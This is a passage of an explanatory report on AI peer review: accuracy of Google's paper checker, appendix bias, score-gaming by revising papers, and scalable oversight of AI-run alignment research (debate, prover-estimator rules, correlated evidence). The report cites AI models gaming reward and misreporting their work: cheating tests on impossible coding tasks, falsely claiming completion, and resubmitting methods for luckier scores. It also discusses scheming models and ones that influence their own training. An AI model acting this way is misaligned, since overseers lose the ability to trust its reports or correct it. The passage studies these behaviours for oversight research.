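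Part of the rise from 21.1% comes from easier marking. The 2025 grader required an exact match of keywords, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description. Google's team also left out the duplicated figures and similar errors that make up much of SPOT. The comparison between one reading and the full tool is fairer, since both had the same papers and grader, and a person checked every grade. But 89.7% is 26 errors out of 29, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 96%, and the test doesn't penalize false alarms. The errors were already public, so the model may have memorized them or the tool may have found a retraction notice online.

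Google also offered the tool to authors submitting to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. Over 90% of those who answered a survey called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. Many authors evidently found a review helpful even though much of it was wrong. They know their own paper well enough to dismiss a false criticism quickly, which an editor often can't do.

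| Survey answer | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Ran new experiments because of it | – | 31% |

The 35% covers only authors whose papers had theoretical results. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions to the two conferences. Authors who liked it may have been more likely to answer.

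ICLR offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to its authors in September 2026 and did not share the tool's feedback with reviewers or area chairs (Andreas, Van den Broeck et al., *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, 2026). In October, Google released a public successor, Deep Review, which gives each user two free reviews a week. Users of the earlier tool had reported that it sometimes wrongly challenged correct proofs (Torres, *No. 030*, 2026). Google's team also lists this among the tool's most common problems and says it is still working on it.

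Alex Byrnes, who writes the newsletter *The Red Team of Science*, described Deep Review as "impressive, flawed, and historic" in *A review of Google’s AI paper checker* (2026). That description also fits the pilot evidence, but the 89.7% comes from Google's own test of the earlier tool, so it isn't an independent measure of Deep Review's accuracy.

### Criticisms drawn from the appendix

AI reviewers can find serious errors and still bury them under minor complaints. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) looked for this problem in a study of 2,000 papers. They asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and 6.1 Sol) and two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review 800 recent conference papers, each with an appendix of at least 15 pages. Each model then identified the section that each criticism in its own reviews was based on.

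Almost all the models based more than half of their criticisms at least partly on the appendix. The average was 62.0% on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, while human reviewers of ICLR papers between 2021 and 2024 based only 8.4% of theirs on the appendix. The older GPT-5 was below 30%, so newer models seem to use the appendix more.

Only 14.2% of the AI criticisms rested on the appendix alone, and the rest of the 62% also involved the main text, so the 62% is not a rate of nitpicking. One criticism pointed out that an equation in the main text used a weight of T, while the appendix gave it as 1.0. Readers need to know if the authors ran something other than what they describe. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or useful.

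The length of the papers also matters. If a paper has ten pages of main text and fifteen of appendix, a reviewer who spread criticisms evenly over the pages would direct 60% of them at the appendix, which is close to the AI average. This fits the researchers' explanation that models give every line about the same weight, while people treat the main text as the paper and the appendix as support.

Ghosh and colleagues also say that AI criticisms of the appendix rarely engage with a paper's core idea, but by their own classification, human criticisms rarely did either. The core idea accounted for 1.4% of the AI criticisms that drew on the appendix and 1.7% of the human ones. The difference was larger for criticisms of presentation, such as complaints that authors had moved an essential explanation out of the main text, which made up 32.2% of the human criticisms and 2.1% of the AI ones. The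 models more often asked for extra experiments, repeated runs and significance tests.

Human reviews are now changing in the same direction. The share of their criticisms that drew on the appendix stayed between 6% and 12% every year from 2020 to 2025, then jumped to 27.6% in the reviews written for ICLR 2027. Reviewers are most likely copying criticisms from AI, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If copying caused the whole increase, and 62% of copied criticisms drew on the appendix, about 36% of the criticisms in those reviews would have come from AI. Studies that use recent conference reviews as their human standard may therefore be comparing AI reviews with reviews that are themselves partly AI-generated.

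Limiting the number of criticisms may reduce nitpicking. Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers only five criticisms per paper, and experts rated the correct ones as more significant on average than the best human reviewer's correct ones. Those AI reviewers used older models than the appendix study did, so the limit should be tested again on newer models. An editor could ask for the five most serious problems with a paper's main claims, and send the authors a separate, optional list of smaller inconsistencies.

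## Revising papers to satisfy AI reviewers

Researchers can get an AI review of their paper in minutes, revise the paper, and get another review before submitting it. Suppose a paper gets 5 out of 10 from an AI reviewer, with comments that an average in the text doesn't match the table and that the contribution is unclear. Recalculating and correcting the average removes an error, whatever the next score is. But if the author rewords the paper until an AI reviewer gives it a 7, the higher score may come from a clearer paper, a style that the model scores highly, or luck. So the Goodhart effect can appear even when no one is training a model.

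### Scores that rise without new results

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested this on 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-processing conferences. About a third of the papers had been rejected. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, and then edited it in response. This cycle ran ten times. One set of instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, another neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes, and a third allowed anything, including invented evidence. For comparison, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten more times.

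| Instructions | Score rose | Score fell | Score rose (rejected papers) | Score fell (rejected papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 22.4% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| Neutral | 30.6% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 25.9% |
| Anything allowed | 35.6% | 28.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% |

Scores rose for 36% of edited papers, but also for 27% of papers that nobody had edited. Cosmetic editing had a small effect overall and a larger one on rejected papers. The neutral instructions made no significant difference, and permission to invent evidence helped significantly only on rejected papers. The editing model rarely used that permission, so the last result doesn't show that AI reviewers catch fabrication.

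Hatzel and colleagues tried to keep the edits cosmetic by listing the permitted types and having the model reject any others. Some permitted edits reorganised the text, which can make an argument easier to follow, so the researchers do not settle how much of the gain came from gaming the reviewer. They did not have people review the papers before and after editing, or try a different model as the reviewer.

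The score was also a poor target. When four open models each read the same paper three times with the same prompt, the scores differed for 40.5% of papers. An author who keeps requesting scores and stops at the best one will often think the paper has improved when it hasn't. The most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, only slightly better than guessing 2.5 for every paper, which missed it by 0.68.

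The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, May 2026) found a clearer effect. Two GPT models rewrote 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers in response to an AI review, without running new experiments, and three AI reviewers scored the papers before and after. The test used four versions of the instructions. The average score rose by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all 24 combinations of rewriting model, reviewer and instructions. Each rewrite took a single pass and cost about 25 cents.

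Baumann and colleagues counted which words had changed to see whether the papers had gained any substance. Most changes were stylistic. Most of the others added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, which made the papers worse. But word counts don't measure whether readers found the new versions clearer. Hatzel and colleagues also object that the instructions did not strictly forbid changes of substance. They adapted the instructions into a neutral version by removing the parts that might invite such changes, and the effect mostly went away.

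Improving a paper's wording can be worthwhile. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper's presentation without changing its results. In blind comparisons, most readers preferred the revised version for 287 of 364 papers (79%). The published confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0% doesn't match that count, which would give roughly 75% to 83%, but both ranges are well above half. Readers' preferences are still weak evidence of whether a paper's conclusions are right.

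### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

If AI reviewers reward a style, papers written by AI should do well with them. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers from the keywords of 100 human-written ICLR papers. Another DeepSeek model then reviewed both sets. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were close, at 6.21 for the AI-written papers and 5.94 for the human-written ones, but papers needed a 6 to pass, so a small difference in score changed the outcome for many of them.

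To save time and money, the researchers had the writing model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them, so the AI-written papers contained no real findings. More than three-quarters of them still passed review, though a reviewer who sees only the text may have no way to tell that the results were invented.

To test whether the AI-written papers were better in other respects, Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with 30 judgements (17 to 10, with three ties), which is too few to show that people prefer human-written papers in general. The pairs with the largest gaps are also those where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt the AI reviewer's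 preference, since people did not share it even where it was strongest.

Another test gives more direct evidence that style affects scores. When a model reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers and kept the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The AI reviewer also gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts used more negative words, as papers about risks and biases tend to. This is only a correlation, but if the reviewer does lower scores for bad news, an author who revises for the score has a reason to play down a method's weaknesses.

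Real conference reviews show much less favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At ICLR, reviewers who had used AI rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and rated the remaining papers only 0.25 points higher. This apparent favouritism of about 0.38 points shrank to about 0.10 in comparisons between reviews of the same paper, and the remaining difference could have been chance. Reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. One analysis still found some favouritism towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality, where decisions are closest.

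Leniency could explain why so many of Li's AI-written papers passed, but not why they outscored the human-written ones. The two studies also tested different material, since Li's papers and reviews came entirely from AI, while people contributed to most of the conference material. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews, it gave nearly every paper, good or bad, a 6 or 7.

It is unclear whether newer models have the same preference. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers, but these models are old. Baumann and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the GPT reviewers tended to reward the rewritten papers more than Claude did. That may be because GPT models rewrote the papers, or because GPT reviewers respond more to any rewriting. Having Claude rewrite some of the papers would help separate these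 explanations.

### Revising the research as well as the text

Running new experiments can answer criticisms that rewording a paper can't. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a system that edits a paper's code, runs new experiments and rewrites the text. Over five rounds, the system revised 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of which had been rejected. It used human reviews in the first round and a new AI review of the latest draft in each later round. The AI reviewer never saw earlier drafts or scores.

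When only each paper's best version is counted, the average score from the AI reviewer that guided the work rose from 5.37 to 6.53. The average from a different AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half as much. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates both gains, and the two reviewers may score papers similarly. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores.

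The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, thin evidence and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 objections to the papers' ideas that remained after five rounds of revision. Fourteen cited earlier work, and in every case that work existed and supported the objection. If the system had only learned to get better reviews, these valid objections might have disappeared. The study relies on AI reviewers throughout, so it doesn't show whether experts would consider the 128 weaknesses resolved.

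Outside such experiments, most authors do little with AI feedback they didn't ask for. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a randomised trial on 31,020 preprints in 2024 and emailed authors AI feedback on half of them. Authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions within a month, or about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers. There was weak evidence that they also made more substantive changes. The other authors received no email, so part of the increase may have come from being reminded of the paper. The trial did not measure whether the papers got better.

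### Fewer errors in new mathematics papers

Searching for counterexamples tests a mathematics paper in a way that doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, because a single counterexample proves that a theorem is false as stated. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a study of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the papers' main theorems and searched for counterexamples, and the researchers had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

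| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The fall in major errors to 1.46% is based on very few papers: two of 137 had major errors, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, but the true rate could easily be 4% or 5%. The evidence is much stronger for the rise in papers without any counterexample, from 234 of 656 to 83 of 137.

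Gehrunger thinks the likely cause is that authors now check their own papers with AI and fix the mistakes it finds. Many colleagues have told him that they check drafts this way and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also says the models have become drastically better at catching mistakes in recent months, which fits the timing.

He also suggests that the check may be missing errors that are still there, because a model may be worse at spotting errors in an argument that a model wrote. Over a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use during those two months. Alternatively, AI may write more reliable proofs than people do, or the later papers may come from fields where counterexamples are harder to construct. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have been trained on corrections to some of the older papers, which would make their errors easier to find.

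Even if authors' checks explain the whole change, the count will exaggerate the improvement when authors and researchers use similar models. Suppose 6% of papers have a major error that these models can find and another 6% have one that they can't. If every author fixes the findable errors, the measured rate falls from 6% to zero, while the true rate falls from 12% to 6%. Experts or a very different system could check a sample of the newer papers to estimate how many still have major errors. Comparing authors who say they ran an AI check with those who say they didn't would test Gehrunger's explanation more directly.

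### Fixing a flaw or raising a score

The rewriting models in these studies all worked from written reviews, so listing specific flaws in a review does not prevent score-chasing. What the author treats as success matters more. An author who works through the reviewer's claims keeps at the mismatched average until it agrees with the table or the reviewer turns out to have been wrong, whereas one who works towards a score can leave the mismatch alone if the next reviewer misses it.

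Experiments have shown directly that AI scores can rise without new results. The conclusion that the papers were no better is partly an inference, because neither Hatzel's team nor Baumann's had experts review both versions. The best human evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also revised 22 of the AI-written papers that had failed. Human checkers found that 81 (47%) of the 174 criticisms in the AI reviews that editing could address had led to an improvement. Another 56 criticisms needed more than editing. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after this revision, and all the papers passed after at most one more revision, with many of their known flaws still in place. Some of the rise was probably luck, since papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading anyway.

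Those 81 improvements, the results of AppliedScientist and, less certainly, Gehrunger's counts support the view that revising against confirmable claims improves papers. None of these studies used the same papers to compare this approach with revising for a higher score. In a direct test, researchers would revise one copy of each paper claim by claim and another for the highest score, then have experts judge both without knowing which was which. For now, the main argument is logical. A theorem with a valid counterexample is false whoever reviews it, so correcting it is an improvement even if no score changes.

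Some newer tools build on this difference. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that compares numbers with tables and text with code, and reruns experiments. It ties each comment to an exact sentence, equation or line of code, so an author can quickly dismiss an invented flaw. It leaves people to judge whether the research question is worth asking. *Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a safeguard for revision in which a second model checks every changed paragraph against the original manuscript, the code and the experimental outputs, and keeps only the changes they support. This could remove many of the unsupported interpretations that Baumann and colleagues found. The revising model may also leave a reported problem alone if the paper doesn't need the suggested change.

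Authors can apply the same idea without special tools by confirming each of the AI reviewer's claims before acting on it and noting what they changed and why. A journal that uses AI reviews could ask for those notes and ignore any AI scores that authors report. It should also give less weight to an AI review that finds no flaws if the authors have already revised the paper using feedback from a similar model.

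## AI review of alignment research, where errors are hard to confirm

A reviewer can disprove a claimed theorem with a counterexample or confirm a bug by making the program crash. Some claims in alignment research can be checked just as conclusively, but there is no such test for the field's most important question, whether a powerful new model is safe to release, because researchers can't release the model just to see whether it causes a catastrophe.

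*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could convince careful reviewers and still be badly wrong, even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

### How research without sabotage could mislead

One paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches how to make the next one safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the model and sets it to work on its successor.

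Errors in alignment research are hard to confirm partly because researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, simulated attacks and readings of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour after release. The point is hard to dispute for rare and disastrous behaviour, but it applies less to common faults such as flattery, which developers can observe in a released model and correct.

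No single proxy is conclusive, so the assessment has to combine many results. The uncertainties in those results are often correlated, for example because several experiments use the same method. Anyone who treats the results as independent evidence will be overconfident, even if every paper is correct.

Bowkis and colleagues then argue that both judgements are hard-to-supervise tasks because people are systematically bad at them. Their evidence is mostly historical. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The example shows that a whole field can share an error, but not how often experts misjudge safety evidence.

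Training adds to the problem because if people reward AI research that looks right to them, the errors that remain are the ones they tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues see signs of this in current models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. But these failures don't show that errors are getting past reviewers, since people caught them. The most direct evidence for that is still the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, which has the faults described earlier.

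Some AI mistakes may also differ from human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. In alignment research, a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. A gradual release would expose some errors, but it would not expose a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

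### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of what drives AI behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be undermined.

Suppose that before anyone studies the model, there is a 20% chance that it is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. Each independent reassuring paper then halves the odds, so ten of them reduce the odds to 1 to 4,096, or a probability of about 0.02%.

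Now suppose the shared theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the papers come out equally reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The ten papers then multiply the odds by

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

instead of by (1/2)¹⁰, which is about 0.001. The probability of scheming is 2.46%, a hundred times the first estimate.

| Evidence | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
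| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 2.46% |
| The same ten and an eleventh that shares the theory | 2.45% |
| The same ten and one that doesn't need the theory | 1.25% |
| The same ten, with the theory's chance of being right raised to 99% | 0.27% |

The probability can't fall below about 2.4%, however many papers rely on the theory. A developer would learn much more from one study that doesn't depend on the theory, or from testing the theory itself. A critic that reads the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong, because each paper's conclusions follow from its assumption. The critic needs to compare the papers and identify which single mistake would undermine most of them.

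The numbers depend on someone having noticed the shared theory and assigned it a probability. Bowkis and colleagues expect many links between papers to go unnoticed. AI researchers with the same weights can share a mistake, as can human reviewers with the same training. Eleven AI reviewers all missed the same seven errors planted in psychology papers. A link can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

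Developers could reduce the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them. Engineers who write safety cases for other systems sometimes map the dependencies in their evidence as a network of probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing such techniques, but these help only with the dependencies that someone thought to include.

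### The case for optimism

Jan Leike has long argued that people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he cites the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, described earlier. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions.

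That figure is less impressive than it sounds, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed on 62.5% of them. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the accepted papers were correct.

Leike's other argument is harder to answer. He says that if experts couldn't recognise good alignment research, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else, so research by people alone would be in trouble too. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) offers a partial reply. People judge a colleague's work partly by knowing that the colleague is trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they may need to check the work itself more thoroughly.

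Leike also lists exceptions. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this trick will approve the code. If reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it may be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that there had been little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although much of Anthropic's scalable oversight research in 2025 had aimed at them. Leike remained optimistic because researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment, and because the immediate goal is only to build an AI that does research as well as people do, and people can still read its work. Such an AI could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

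One reader replied that all research involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, and a field run by one model would lose that variety. Replication removes errors due to chance, but a model that misinterprets an experiment will probably misinterpret the repeat.

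Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of alignment research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies. Other work resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics constrain what people can believe. Conceptual research has neither kind of check, so people have to evaluate it mostly by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the first two kinds, which could then help improve methods of checking the third, but warns that the whole effort could plausibly fail.

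One method is to study how well a model's skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones. If people can check problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success is some evidence that the model will also be able to solve problems at the third. But Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this on the real task, and conceptual problems may differ from checkable ones in more than difficulty.

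### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on alignment research whose results can be measured. They gave AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

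Three to five public benchmarks defined success on each fault. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the values for each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore give an overall score of 0, so a method couldn't succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another.

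The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and the team kept another benchmark for each fault completely hidden from them. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations.

The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI because it could learn from its results and pick the best of roughly 150 methods, while people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed.

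The study avoids the hardest problems in Bowkis's argument because the team chose the benchmarks in advance. Nobody had to judge whether a method sounded convincing, and the AI researchers couldn't redefine success after seeing the results. The study doesn't show that a model that passes these benchmarks is safe. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that their results may not apply to open-ended research.

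Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of it became a reported result. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise.

### Debate as repeated criticism

Without a benchmark, a critique may be hard to judge by itself, but a reply from the author can help. In a debate, two models take turns criticising and defending a piece of work in front of a judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with code. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the author defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation,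 and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to check the version number.

Debate has had encouraging results with human judges on reading tests. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people judging questions about stories they couldn't read in full were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with AI debaters, in which debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges.

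The debaters in these tests had read the story and could quote it, while the judges had not read it, which may explain much of the benefit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, found that when a model judge lacked the text, debate beat having the judge answer directly, but results on other tasks were mixed. Seeing two opposing arguments didn't clearly change people's accuracy in Jain's fact-checking study. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a model judge raised the peak accuracy of a mathematics author by only about two points. None of these tests involved judging a body of alignment research.

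### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debate can fail even when the honest side knows the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

In one example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. To support this, the debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one means finding a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time, so the honest debater has to guess.

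Leike thinks an AI critic could settle this case by explaining the quick test to the judge. When there is no such test, Leike's rule is to reject any work whose author can't provide evidence for it. This is safe, but it also rejects correct work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, called prover-estimator debate. The prover divides its argument into subclaims, and the estimator, which acts as the critic, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues until it reaches a subclaim that a person can check.

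Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and the whole argument, which needs all ten, no chance. If the prover bets that the estimate for some subclaim is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

A dishonest prover therefore can't benefit from a flaw that nobody can locate. In an ordinary debate, the honest critic would have only a one-in-ten chance of picking the false subclaim.

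The main drawback is that the rules can also make a correct argument lose. An honest prover is sure to win only if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. The claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 when two-thirds of them do.

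The guarantee also weakens quickly as the debate gets deeper. An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 5, this minimum is 1/4,096, which may be hard to detect in noisy training. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so each step can have only a few.

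In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. So experts in alignment research do make serious errors in published work, though in this case there was a proof to check.

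*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines another weakness in the 2025 version. One way to make an argument stable in that version was to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence, but the judge can't verify that they are independent, which is the same difficulty as in the ten-papers problem. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, also conclude that existing forms of debate don't handle related evidence well.

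Models trained under these rules may not behave as the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. The theorem applies when both sides have found their best strategies, and ordinary training may not find them.

### Weak critics and strong authors

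If AI authors become better than any available critic, a critic could still help by pointing them in the right direction. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having small models criticise the answers of larger ones, which the larger models then revised. After one revision, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on science questions, from 61.6% to 72.1% on following instructions, and from 71.7% to 75.0% on competition mathematics. The mathematics gain was two more problems solved out of 60, with a critic that solved 40% on its own.

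The researchers didn't test how much the larger model would have improved by revising its answer without a critique, but another part of the study suggests that it might have improved a lot. The table shows the percentage of questions solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The researchers used the known answers to look for a harmful critique, which had made a correct answer wrong, or a helpful one, which had made a wrong answer correct. They then reused that critique for all 16 attempts.

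| Test | No critique or revision | Harmful critique | A new critique each time | Helpful critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 83.8% | 83.3% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

On instruction-following tasks, scores rose ten points even with harmful critiques, so most of the benefit probably came from revising itself. On science questions, the quality of the critique mattered much more, and harmful critiques eliminated the entire gain.

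Jin and colleagues also trained the larger models to answer as they would after reading a good critique. They counted a critique as good only if it led to a correct answer and passed a check for relevance. Average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. Both the training and the evidence that a critique helped therefore depended on answer keys, which a safety assessment doesn't have.

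### Mutual criticism and persuasion

AIs doing alignment research could also criticise one another's work, but this may only make them agree. When the AI reviewers in Wei's study of conference papers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. A team of AIs doing research may therefore need a critic that works separately from the rest, and people should measure how many errors it finds.

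A persuasive author can also talk an evaluator out of a correct criticism. In experiments, conversations with AI have shifted people's political opinions, but it is less clear how easily AI could mislead an expert about a technical claim the expert can check. The risk still gives organisers a reason to have evaluators record their verdict on a flaw before reading the author's defence.

In Khan's experiments, judges became more accurate when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive, so persuasiveness doesn't always favour the side that is wrong. This is a reason to give the critic as much ability and computation as the author, though doing so wouldn't help with a flaw that neither can find.

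### When review can keep pace

Review can keep pace with AI-written research only if evaluators can check claims as fast as critics produce them. Suppose AI authors write 40 papers a week, a critic makes eight claims about each, and each claim takes half an hour to check. Checking them all takes 160 hours a week, which requires four full-time evaluators. If the number of papers doubles, the developer needs four more evaluators, fewer claims per paper, or critiques that take half as long to check.

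A fast critic doesn't help if it misses the important errors. Developers need to measure how often it finds the kinds of errors that current AI authors make, and repeat the measurement whenever those authors change. Part of the evidence has to come from outside the models, through experiments, proofs or experts with plenty of time. Without it, an AI author can keep raising its scores during training by learning to exploit the critic.

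The safety assessment also needs evidence that wouldn't all fail together. Critics from different companies help somewhat, but they may all accept the same popular theory. It is better to list the assumptions that most of the evidence depends on and pay separate teams to try to disprove them.

Finally, developers need a rule for disputes that nobody can settle. If a critic raises a serious objection and the author can't answer it with evidence that people can check, the research shouldn't count in favour of releasing a model. This rule will sometimes delay a safe model. It also gives critics an easy way to block good work, so evaluators should record how often each critic's objections turn out to be wrong.

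These conditions are realistic for research with good benchmarks and for much experimental work, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for the final judgement about whether a powerful model is safe.

### A test with errors hidden in a body of research

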